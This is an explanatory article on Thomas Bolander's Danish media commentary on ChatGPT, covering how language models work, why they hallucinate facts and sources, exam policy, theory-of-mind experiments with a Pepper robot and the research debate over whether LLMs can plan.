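# Thomas Bolander on ChatGPT and the limits of large language models in the Danish media

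## Who Thomas Bolander is and what he has published on ChatGPT

Thomas Bolander is a professor of logic and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU). He works on computers and robots that can take account of what the people around them know and want. He is also a science communicator who was explaining AI to Danes long before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Since ChatGPT's release, interviewers have asked him what such systems can do and where they fail.

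Bolander's research belongs mostly to an older branch of AI, in which a computer reasons from explicit facts and rules. He therefore comments on ChatGPT as someone who knows AI well but works mainly in another part of the field.

### Career and research

According to DTU's *Professor Thomas Bolander turns 50* (2022), Bolander took an engineering degree at DTU in 1999 and a PhD in logic in 2004, and he has been a professor there since 2019. That year he also published a book for general readers, *Hvordan ser fremtiden ud med kunstig intelligens* ("What does the future look like with artificial intelligence"), and won the H.C. Ørsted Medal in silver for science communication. Selskabet for Naturlærens Udbredelse, a Danish society for spreading knowledge of natural science, awards the medal. Bolander also lists two teaching prizes and a 2024 lifetime achievement award in AI in *Awards*.

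Bolander was talking about intelligence and machines on the radio channel DR P1 as early as March 2014, according to DTU's *Media contributions*. By October 2022, DTU had counted more than 100 public lectures and debates by him over five years. In one of his regular demonstrations, he plays a piece of baroque music and a piece by a computer that has learned some of the rules of baroque music, then asks the audience to vote on which is which, and many guess wrong. A month after DTU published that description, ChatGPT let anyone with a browser generate text that can be similarly hard to tell from a person's.

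Bolander has also advised on policy. He sat on the SIRI Commission, which the politician Ida Auken and the engineers' association IDA set up to look at the future of AI in Denmark, and later joined a government expert group on tech giants. He also gave feedback on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, as DTU wrote in *Development happens faster than ever but how far have we come* (2024).

*Synergies Between Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Bolander (2016), illustrates his research with a robot's failure described in a 2009 article. Some American hospitals used a delivery robot named TUG, which announced its arrival in the same way whether the ward was quiet or busy. One worker, who was on the phone at the time, threatened to kick it in the camera. Another found it insulting that staff stood aside for patients while the robot kept going. Bolander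 concluded that a helpful robot needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, intend and want, as well as the ability to plan its actions.

He combines the two in epistemic planning, where a plan accounts for what each participant knows or believes. DTU, his university, credits him with creating this branch of research, in a birthday profile that is bound to be generous. He leads a project on attention in epistemic planning that the Danish Council for Independent Research funds from 2025 to 2029, according to DTU's *Research projects*. He also takes part in a project from 2023 to 2026 on "contestable" AI in health care, law and finance, meaning AI whose decisions people can challenge.

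### Symbolic and sub-symbolic AI

Bolander gave the TUG lecture on 23 November 2016, six years before ChatGPT, and much of it was about two ways of building AI. Symbolic AI, which dates from the 1950s, imitates conscious reasoning. The program has an explicit description of the world and uses it to search, plan or deduce. Sub-symbolic AI, which he dated from the 1980s, imitates the physical processes in the brain. It learns patterns from data and stores them as numbers in an artificial neural network. Bolander labelled symbolic AI "robust, predictable" and sub-symbolic AI "flexible, learning".

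The robustness is easiest to see in a puzzle from the lecture. Three blocks stand in a tower with C on top, B in the middle and A at the bottom, and the goal is to reverse their order. A planning program receives the starting position, the goal and a list of possible moves. It tries sequences of moves on its own description of the blocks until one reaches the goal. The shortest plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. If the description is right, the plan works, and anybody can check it move by move.

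But somebody has to supply the description. Bolander's example was the video game Pac-Man, in which the player steers a figure through a maze, eating pills and avoiding ghosts. The rule for a move is that Pac-Man can go to a neighbouring square if he is alive. Afterwards he is on the new square and no longer on the old one, any pill on the new square is gone, and if a ghost is there he is dead. Researchers have traditionally written such rules by hand, though Bolander listed several attempts to make programs learn them, including work of his own from 2015. A program that has the right rule can use it on every level of the game. Bolander argued that the skill of the neural network Google DeepMind had taught to play arcade games by trial and error did not generalise in that way.

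The symbolic approach is weak at tasks for which nobody can write the rules, such as recognizing a dog in a photograph. DTU's *Artificial intelligence*, a web page that lists Bolander as a contact, makes roughly the same distinction between symbolic methods, which find the best chess move or the best route from A to B, and deep neural networks, which handle images and text.

In 2016 Bolander wanted to combine symbolic and sub-symbolic AI. One of his examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, because it learned from data but also searched through possible moves while it played. He also counted DeepMind's arcade game player as a mixture because he classified reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, as symbolic, which is unusual. He considered perception and learning sub-symbolic, and reasoning, planning and interaction with others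 symbolic.

ChatGPT made that sorting harder to maintain, because a language model is sub-symbolic, yet people ask it for plans and arguments every day. The slides describe the field before ChatGPT, as do the ones in which Bolander (2017) told DTU alumni that the AI systems of the day solved well-defined, limited problems. That description fitted image recognisers and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but it does not fit a chatbot that takes requests on any subject. His explanation of the AI boom in the same lecture has held up better. He attributed it less to new algorithms with higher cognitive abilities than to computing power and data, and developers went on to improve language models in large part by adding more of both.

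### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes the text so far and computes, for each token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A separate algorithm then picks the next token, as Bosselut (2023) explained to an audience at the Swiss university EPFL in *ChatGPT & the Future of Generative AI*. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

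Suppose a user asks where the statue of the Little Mermaid is, and the model has so far written "The statue is in". The numbers here are fictitious:

| Next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 80% |
| Denmark | 12% |
| the | 5% |
| Aarhus | 1% |
| all others together | 2% |

The algorithm can always take the most probable token. It can also draw lots in proportion to the probabilities, which makes for less monotonous prose and is one reason why the same question can get two different answers. Say it draws "Copenhagen". The network now computes a fresh set of probabilities for what follows "The statue is in Copenhagen", and a full stop might get 70%. The probability of this whole ending is the product of the two steps, 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. For a text of *n* tokens the general formula is

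$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The loop ends when the algorithm picks a special token that means "stop".

When the one draw in a hundred gives "Aarhus", the network carries on from the false sentence just as it would from a true one, perhaps with a few words about the city's harbour front. It does so because every token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next prediction, as Pollin explained in *Large Language Models Fundamentals*, a workshop for humanities researchers. No step in the loop compares the text with the world, whereas the planning program with the blocks discards any move whose conditions do not hold. A neural network might still learn to perform something like such a check, and much of the argument over whether language models reason is about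 how far they have learned to do this.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network on existing text, have it predict each next token and compare the prediction with the actual token. Slides from VSC, the Flemish supercomputer centre, use a line of computer code as an example. After "for ( i" the network gives "=" a probability of 59%, "in" 22%, ";" 4% and "cow" 1%. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token. If the code continues with "=", the loss is −ln 0.59, or about 0.53. If it continued with "cow", the loss would be about 4.6. After each comparison, the training program adjusts the numbers in the network slightly to reduce the loss, and it repeats this across an enormous amount of text. The network picks up the grammar of the programming language and the whereabouts of the Little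 Mermaid without anyone typing them in, because they help it to predict.

The first round of training produces a base model, which continues text and is not yet a chatbot. Given the text "Where is the Little Mermaid?", it may answer, or it may add three more quiz questions, since the web is full of quizzes. Developers therefore train it further. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Christiansen summed up ChatGPT and GPT-4 as next-word prediction followed by fine-tuning with human feedback. In the standard version of the method, people compare several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The model still generates text in the same loop, but the further training shifts the probabilities so that a direct and helpful answer becomes the likely continuation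 of a question. It also rewards whatever the human judges like, which can include confident answers that are wrong.

The loop also affects planning and reasoning. VSC notes that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. The model then has those steps in its context, as well as the question, when it comes to the conclusion.

### The record since November 2022

Bolander's commentary since ChatGPT's release includes two interviews and two articles. The earliest appeared in Uniavisen, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, within five months of the release. Both articles are on Videnskab.dk, a Danish science news site that also publishes pieces by researchers.

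| Date | Outlet | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Uniavisen | Interview | GPT-4 in his daily work; AI at exams |
| March 2024 | DTU | Interview | How far AI has come |
| 24 September 2025 | Videnskab.dk | Article | Where customers prefer chatbots and AI agents |
| 25 May 2026 | Videnskab.dk | Article | How far humanoid robots have come |

The table does not cover the archives of the broadcaster DR, the newspapers Politiken, Berlingske and Ingeniøren, or podcasts, so the full list is probably longer. Videnskab.dk's list of his latest articles shows none between February 2021, when he wrote about robot colleagues that must understand what people want, and September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release.

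In *Humanoide robotter*, the most recent item, Bolander started from two pieces of news: a humanoid robot had run a half marathon in China, and Danish developers were working on humanoids that put goods on supermarket shelves. He asked whether people would soon be able to buy one that cooks, vacuums, changes the sheets and goes to the kiosk for milk. He found this hard to answer, partly because it is very difficult to make a robot that gets around in the human world "fleksibelt og robust" (flexibly and robustly). He had put nearly the same two words on opposite sides of his slide ten years earlier, but a household robot needs both qualities. In his own research he has used Pepper, a wheeled robot with arms and a head that SoftBank Robotics launched in 2014, and he warned readers not to let it carry anything much heavier than a table-tennis ball.

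The two interviews are the most important sources for his views on language models, but both are old by the standards of the field. The ChatGPT he discussed in April 2023 ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before and which he was already using in his daily work. In March 2024 he told DTU that AI had by no means reached its limit, so he expected the systems he was describing to be overtaken.

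## ChatGPT as a reference tool and the errors it makes

In April 2023 Bolander used GPT-4 mostly for looking things up. He said in Uniavisen's *The future is now* (2023) that it would not do all his work, but that asking it questions saved him the time and effort of searching. The first answer was typically very general, so he asked for more detail. He called this "a kind of next level" compared with opening a book or searching Google, because a user can ask for clarification and follow up.

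Bolander praised the dialogue with ChatGPT but made no claim about the accuracy of its answers. When a search engine gives poor results, the user has to think of better search words. ChatGPT users can follow up on a vague paragraph by asking for an example or the meaning of a word, and the model has the earlier exchange in its context when it answers.

Chatbots are convenient but may narrow the information people find. Researchers tested 27 language models, and even the best gave just under a fifth less varied information than Google, according to B.T.'s *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026). People who search with a chatbot get fewer nuances and a narrower range of sources, and the researchers warn of a "videnskollaps" (knowledge collapse) in the long run. Follow-up questions help only with what the user thinks to ask about, and a first-year student may not ask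 about a rival theory that a professor knows. More varied search results aren't necessarily better, though, because the variety can come from poor-quality results.

### Exams

Uniavisen had called Bolander about exams. The University of Copenhagen had banned ChatGPT from its winter exams, but in March 2023 it began allowing students to use it where a course's exam rules explicitly permitted it. That same month, DTU decided to have students write some exams by hand, with no computer or internet.

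Bolander compared ChatGPT with calculators and Google, which teachers permit at exams where the calculation or the search "is not a key part of the assignment". That condition explains how he could expect AI to become an ordinary tool and still keep it out of his own exams that summer. He also expected people to rely less on rote learning, just as they stopped doing some tasks themselves once they had computers.

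He said he could protect his exams by using images, tables or data sets that "the current publicly available version" could not yet decode. That precaution was sound for about one exam season. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 reading images at its launch in March 2023 but had not released that feature to the public. In July it gave paying users a tool that runs code on data files they upload, and in September it began letting them upload pictures. In 2026 the leading chatbots routinely read photographs, charts and scanned tables, and they can analyse a spreadsheet by writing and running a program. They still misread some images, but including a picture in an exam question no longer prevents students from using a chatbot to answer it.

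Tanya Karoli Christensen, a professor of linguistics in Copenhagen, had a similar idea in the same article. She suggested basing the exam on a video of people speaking Danish, so that anyone cheating would have to transcribe it first. That has become easier too. Her other suggestion holds up better because it does not depend on finding something the machine cannot do. Students would hand in their prompt, the text ChatGPT produced, an account of how they checked it and an improved version.

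### Four kinds of fault

People complain about chatbots for several reasons, and Bolander raised only some of them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Fault | Example | Did Bolander raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer too general to help | Asked how to insulate a particular house, the chatbot replies that insulation saves energy | Yes, in April 2023 |
| Invented fact | A wrong opening year for a bridge, stated with confidence | In neither interview |
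| Invented source | A real researcher, a real journal and an article nobody wrote | In neither interview |
| Biased output | A lower rating for a job application when the name sounds foreign | Yes, in March 2024 |

A general answer is the mildest fault because the user can see it and ask again, whereas an invented fact looks like a correct one. *Hallucination* is the usual word for both invented facts and invented sources. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, defines AI hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo of Aarhus University find the word imprecise and potentially stigmatizing. According to Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they would rather name the particular error, for example "hasty generalization", because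 this would help people understand how it came about.

Invented sources caused trouble at Danish universities early on. Rie Snekkerup, the University of Copenhagen's deputy director for education, reported that the "handful" of cheating cases mentioned in Uniavisen included an exam paper with sources that do not exist. In Aarhus, associate professor Jens-Bjørn Riis Andresen tested ChatGPT with questions about Danish Iron Age pottery. According to Omnibus' *AU professor warns*, it readily produced titles of seminal articles by well-known researchers in prestigious journals, some of which were made up. Several students had contacted the university library because they could not find articles that ChatGPT had recommended.

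A language model can easily make up a reference by accident. References have a fixed form, and a model trained on thousands of them can fill in a likely surname, journal and title one token at a time. Each part may be plausible, or even real, when the cited work does not exist. This error is easy to check for, since a search of the library catalogue will usually show whether the work exists.

People often skip that search. B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Danish board on research misconduct concluded that a professor at the University of Copenhagen had used AI to fabricate text and sources in a research article. He admitted making mistakes. A month earlier, Computerworld's *Store konsulenthuse afsløret i pinlige AI-fejl* (2026) described hallucinations in reports from several of the world's largest consultancies.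 The latest was PwC, with wrong footnotes and claims that nobody could document. These cases show that such errors were still being published in 2026, but not how common they are, because newspapers don't report on correct footnotes.

Bias can be harder to spot than a false reference. If a chatbot writes a hundred short stories about a surgeon and a nurse, and the surgeon is a man in 97 of them, no single story contains an error. The pattern appears only when somebody counts, so a developer has to test many outputs to find it, and an ordinary user may never notice.

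The two interviews don't show that Bolander thought hallucination unimportant, since Uniavisen quoted only a few of his remarks in an article about exams and DTU asked him about AI in general. His DTU colleague Ole Winther had already raised the problem on 12 April 2023, twelve days before the Uniavisen article, when he told a conference in Copenhagen that a GPT model produces probable language and has no chance of judging whether it is true. *Videnssøgning, uddannelse og forskning* (2023), a white paper from the conference by the Danish national encyclopedia, lex.dk, called such output "algoritmisk junk" (algorithmic junk). The headline of Metal Supply's *Professor* (2025) carried a warning from another DTU professor, Anders Kristian Munk, that language models "fabulerer" (make things up) and need fencing in.

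### Why models make things up

The best-known recent explanation comes from Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They trace hallucinations to the way developers train and test models, and they found the problem persisting in the most advanced ones. Their paper started a debate among researchers about how models should handle uncertainty, as the Oslo professor Erik Velldal explained in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*

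Half of the explanation concerns the first round of training, where the network learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns, and large models rarely misspell. Birthdays, the paper's main example of facts without a pattern, can't be worked out from anything else about a person, so the network can only learn them from the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. When they asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

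This fits the experience of Mark Friis Hau, a sociologist in Copenhagen who used ChatGPT in a course. He told Uniavisen that ChatGPT "tends to hallucinate" about more recent articles and theorists. People have had little time to write about a recent article, and one published after the training data was collected is not in that data at all.

The other half concerns what happens afterwards. A model could in principle learn to answer "I don't know", but most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Say a model has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing pays. If a wrong answer costs one point, the guess is worth

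$$0.2\times 1-0.8\times 1=-0.6$$

and the model does better to abstain.

The effect on a ranking is easy to underestimate. Imagine two models that know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a 20% chance on each of the other 40. One always guesses and the other abstains when it is unsure:

| | Always guesses | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 60 |
| Wrong | 32 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
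| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 68 | 60 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 36 | 60 |

The model with 32 false answers ranks first under the usual scoring, so a developer who wants the top rank will train a model to guess, perhaps without meaning to.

If the chance of being right is *p* and a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such a penalty to the established tests and stating it in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is. They think a few extra tests for hallucination would do little good if all the others still rewarded guesses.

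### How often it happens

A hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA test consists of short factual questions with one correct answer, which its makers chose partly because GPT-4 had trouble with them. When OpenAI presented the Kalai paper in September 2025, it compared two of its smaller models on this test:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
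| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right but gave about a third as many false answers. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time. It attempted 48% of the questions and got 26% of the total wrong. These results don't describe everyday use, where questions are easier and a chatbot can often search the web, and both models are old by 2026 standards.

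### Rules and mirrors

Bolander's fullest comments on faults are in the March 2024 interview with DTU, and they concern bias. He observed that regulation tends to lag behind, so a technology sometimes does damage before anyone is aware of the problem. Since nobody really knows the limits of AI, he thought society should place high demands on itself when it regulates. He said that if an algorithm makes a model act in a racist or sexist way, the model has shortcomings, and "we must pull it back and reassess it".

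Taken literally, this is a strict rule. Every large model probably gives a biased answer sometimes, so a regulator would have to decide how much bias to allow, how to test for it, and for which uses. The limit should be lower for a model that sorts job applications than for one that writes birthday poems. Bolander did not go into this, which is understandable in a short interview. Withdrawal is also not always possible. OpenAI can withdraw ChatGPT, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

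His next premise was that the faults are "teething problems" of a new technology and developers must push forward to get rid of them. He asked readers to imagine that cars had originally had no side or rear-view mirrors and so caused many accidents when drivers reversed or changed lanes. A government could ban reversing and changing lanes, or somebody could invent mirrors. With AI, he thought, "we will probably have to do both".

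The two comparisons have slightly different implications. Teething ends by itself, but someone has to invent the mirror, the driver has to look in it, and some accidents still happen. Bolander was not discussing hallucinations, but the mirror is the better comparison for them. Links to sources help the user roughly as a mirror helps the driver, but the Copenhagen professor's article shows what can happen when nobody checks them. The rules on research misconduct then apply to the person who signed the text, regardless of which program wrote it.

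Some researchers think hallucinations will never go away. "This isn't fixable," the linguist Emily Bender said in a story carried by Fortune (2023). She saw the problem as inherent in the mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. In the same story, Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, granted that models designed to predict the next word will do so inaccurately at some rate, though developers said they were working to make them more truthful. Dumit and Roepstorff (2025) make a similar objection in the title of their paper, *AI hallucinations are a feature of LLM design, not a bug*. If they are right, hallucinations are not just "teething problems".

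Kalai and colleagues reply that a model does not have to answer. They point out that a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would make a system that never hallucinates, as long as it responded "I don't know" to everything else. This refutes the claim that every possible system must hallucinate, but few people would want such a system. For a model that takes questions on any subject, the dispute is over how well it can distinguish correct answers from guesses. Abstaining when confidence is low prevents some errors but leaves those the model makes with high confidence. Developers may also be reluctant to have a model abstain often, because a user who gets "I don't know" to half of their questions can switch to a competitor's chatbot.

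## Whether language models reason, plan and understand

It is hard to test whether a chatbot can "think", because the word covers several abilities and a system may have one without the others. Reasoning, for instance, means drawing a conclusion that follows from given information. A fair test uses information that is new to the system, so that it can't repeat a memorized answer. For example, a tester might say that all blickets are red, nothing red floats, and the object in the bucket is a blicket. A system that reasons will answer that the object doesn't float, and it will still be right when the tester changes the made-up words or adds steps.

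Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. A plan is easy to grade because a simple program can carry it out. In the three-block puzzle, a plan fails if it moves a block that has another on top of it or leaves the tower in the wrong order, even if the accompanying explanation sounds sensible.

Researchers disagree more about understanding. One way to test for it is to ask a model about unusual uses of ordinary objects. In The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* (2023), a psychologist and a cognitive scientist described asking GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, whether a paper map or a stone would be better for fanning barbecue coals. Its answer was the stone. For covering one's hair at work in a fast-food restaurant, its answer was a hamburger bun rather than a paper sandwich wrapper.

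Anders Søgaard, who studies language models at the University of Copenhagen, is more interested in what the system contains. In slides from 2024, he considered whether a centrifugal governor, the spinning device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, would also have to count as understanding. He thought not, because it may contain a model of something but not of the world. In *Hvorfra ved vi, hvad en sprogmodel ved* ("How do we know what a language model knows"), he explained that many philosophers won't even say that a language model *knows* a fact, because knowing typically requires a theory of the world and a justification, and they think language models lack both.

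A practical way to test whether a chatbot has a world model is to vary the question and compare the answers, since nobody can see a world model just by reading them. If the system understands a situation, its answers should change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when only the wording changes.

In his two interviews, Bolander took no position on whether language models reason, plan or understand. In April 2023 he told Uniavisen that GPT-4 offered "a natural and lively dialogue", which describes what the program is like to use. In March 2024, speaking to DTU about ChatGPT and AI in general, he said that if AI can solve many of our cognitive tasks, people will have to stimulate their own brains, just as those who sit at a screen all day have to get exercise. But solving a cognitive task need not involve understanding, since few people think a pocket calculator understands arithmetic.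 His research shows what his field would require of a machine, but not what he thinks of ChatGPT.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

Psychologists test children's theory of mind with a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the psychologist asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. Children under four generally answer "in the box", because that is where it is. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) translated the story into a logic that a computer can calculate with.

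| Step | The marble is in the | Sally believes it is in the | Anne believes it is in the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves | basket | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble | box | basket | box |
| Sally returns | box | basket | box |

Dynamic epistemic logic represents this with several possible worlds. After Anne's move there are two, the real one with the marble in the box and another with the marble in the basket. Arrows run from each world to the worlds that a person in it considers possible. Anne's arrow from the real world leads back to the real world, while Sally's leads to the other one. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world their arrows reach. With *t* for "the marble is in the basket", *x* for "the marble is in the box" and *B* with a subscript S for "Sally believes", the final situation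 is

$$x\land\neg t\land B_S\,t$$

or, in words, the marble is in the box and not in the basket, but Sally believes it is in the basket.

The program works this out by combining the old situation with a description of the action. Before the move there is a single world *w*, with the marble in the basket. The description of the move contains two events: *e*, in which the marble goes from the basket to the box, and *n*, in which nothing happens. Anne knows what she is doing, so her arrow from *e* leads back to *e*. Sally is outside and thinks nothing is going on, so hers leads from *e* to *n*. The program pairs the world with each event. In (*w*, *e*) the marble is in the box, and in (*w*, *n*) it is still in the basket. It then draws an arrow for person *i* between two pairs by the rule

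$$(w,e)\to_i(v,f)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad w\to_i v\ \text{ and }\ e\to_i f$$

Sally's arrow from *w* leads to *w*, and her arrow from *e* leads to *n*. So her only arrow from the real pair (*w*, *e*) leads to (*w*, *n*), where the marble is in the basket.

Bolander found a flaw in this first version. Its description of Anne's move assumes that Sally doesn't see it, so the program gives Sally a false belief even if she stays in the room and watches. He fixed this by making Sally's arrow depend on whether she can currently see Anne. The same description then works for any move, whoever is watching. It also needs only two events however many people are involved, whereas the standard version needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for *n* people, or 513 for ten.

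The repaired version also handles beliefs about beliefs. In another of Bolander's examples, John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, then secretly watches through the window as Mary moves it to a box. Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is in the drawer. Many adults would have to think for a moment to work this out, but the program reaches this answer with the same procedure it used for Sally.

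Now add a robot that wants Sally to find the marble. Its goal is for the marble to be where Sally believes it is:

$$(t\land B_S\,t)\lor(x\land B_S\,x)$$

The robot can solve the problem in one step, either by putting the marble back in the basket or by telling Sally that it is in the box. Telling Sally is usually better, because if the robot moves the marble while Anne isn't looking, Anne ends up with a false belief. A planning program that represents only the positions of objects would produce neither plan, because it doesn't represent what Sally believes.

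Telling Sally is the plan that the 2014 logic can't represent properly. A true announcement removes every world in which the marble is not in the box, including the only world Sally considered possible. Her arrows then reach no worlds, so every statement is true "in all the worlds they reach". By the definition, she believes both that the marble is in the box and that it isn't. Bolander wrote that revising false beliefs takes another kind of model, called a plausibility model, which ranks the possible worlds so that a person who turns out to be wrong can fall back on a less likely one.

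Epistemic planning combines automated planning with this logic, as Bolander and Hansen (2020) explained in a talk on what a robot would need to help an adult. They listed planning and taking the adult's perspective as things AI could do, but considered working out the adult's goal only partly solved. Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen showed in 2011 that epistemic planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine for every such problem whether a plan exists. Researchers have since found versions that a computer can solve, but these leave out some kinds of action.

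### A robot that passes

Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, put the logic on a Pepper robot with two extra cameras. Fifty people who didn't know the robot played Sally and Anne in pairs, moving coloured cubes between boxes. The robot identified the false belief in all 25 trials. But in most trials it missed at least one action, usually because a cube moved too fast and the picture blurred, and someone had to repeat the action.

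Neural networks recognised the faces and body positions, and the logic kept track of who believed what, a division typical of the combination Bolander argued for in 2016. The logic made no mistakes, so every failure came from perception. The researchers also designed a new test with three people and beliefs about beliefs, worked it out on paper, then acted it out in front of the robot, which passed without any new programming.

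The robot could make simple use of what it had worked out. If somebody said they had come for a cube, it told them if they were wrong about where the cube was. Otherwise it kept quiet, since people find it annoying to hear what they already know. But the system assumed that whatever the robot had registered was true, and it handled only cubes, boxes and people walking in and out.

### Language models on false beliefs

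Researchers normally give a language model the same test as a written story, so camera errors can't affect the result. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2024) wrote 40 new false-belief tasks. Each included control stories in which the character was not mistaken, and versions with the two locations or contents swapped. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all of its stories correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-old children, while the best earlier models solved 20%.

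The objection is that false-belief stories are all over the internet, so a model can learn what the answers look like. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed one detail of such a story by making a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" transparent. A person looking at the bag can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 answered that the person believed it contained chocolate. That answer fails the test of understanding given above, since the transparent bag should have changed the answer and didn't. However, the result dates from 2023, and the model is no longer used.

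Later tests are harder to pass by imitation. *Explore Theory of Mind* (Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for story structures that cause models to make mistakes. GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% on some of the resulting sets of stories. This is a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how the model performs in an average conversation.

*SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) tests a problem closer to that of Bolander's helpful robot. In one of its stories, a can of crisps contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. GPT-4o nearly always recognised what characters like Mary didn't know. But it correctly predicted what they would do next, such as pay or report the mould, in only 49.5% of the stories, and correctly judged whether their behaviour was reasonable in 15.3%. Reminding the model of its first answer and prompting it to think about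 what the character knew raised these figures to 93.5% and 94.7%. GPT-4o could evidently work out what followed from a character's ignorance, but it often needed prompting, and a household robot would have to do this unprompted.

*DEL-ToM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines language models with dynamic epistemic logic, the logic Bolander uses. A language model writes several step-by-step accounts of who believes what, and a second model, trained on examples generated with the logic, scores the steps and picks the best account. This improved the results without changing the language model. All the models in these tests are at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can do in December 2026.

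### The dispute over planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, is the best-known critic of the idea that language models plan. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) he argued that they do approximate retrieval. On this view, a model asked to plan a wedding produces text resembling the wedding plans in its training data, but its plan may have the caterer arrive before the hall opens. He also argues that a language model spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is, whereas a program searching for a solution would need longer for harder problems.

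In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues try to remedy this by pairing the model with an outside checker. The model proposes a plan, and a separate program tests it and sends the errors back. In their experiments, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of block puzzles alone and 82% with up to 15 rounds of corrections.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, weakened the argument about time, because it wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering and could write more of them for a harder problem. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave it 600 block puzzles. They also gave it the same puzzles in disguise, with the ordinary names of the moves replaced by unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast":

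| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| Conventional planning program | 100% | 100% |

The disguise makes no difference to a planning program, which treats the names as labels. Llama's collapse fits approximate retrieval very well. The result for o1-preview is harder to interpret, because it still solved more than half of the puzzles without familiar names to rely on. People would probably do worse on the disguised version too, but nobody would conclude that they can't plan. But on larger puzzles that took 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview solved only about 24%.

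A year later the gap was much smaller. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. The language models still solved fewer problems when the names were disguised, but the drop was smaller than it had been for earlier models.

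Results from 2026 suggest that retrieval is at best an incomplete explanation. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which involves choosing an order of work and changing it when something breaks. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The model can't have retrieved that proof, because nobody had written one. It may well have retrieved many of the techniques, but human mathematicians do that too.

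Kambhampati's case for outside checkers has held up better. The main result on the Poincaré conjecture is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. When a model writes software, it runs the code and the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, which is close to the loop he proposed. The model behind OpenAI's large release of October 2026 received about 4,000 mathematics problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them, roughly 9%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. That is extraordinary for research problems, but someone still has to check which answers are right. The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

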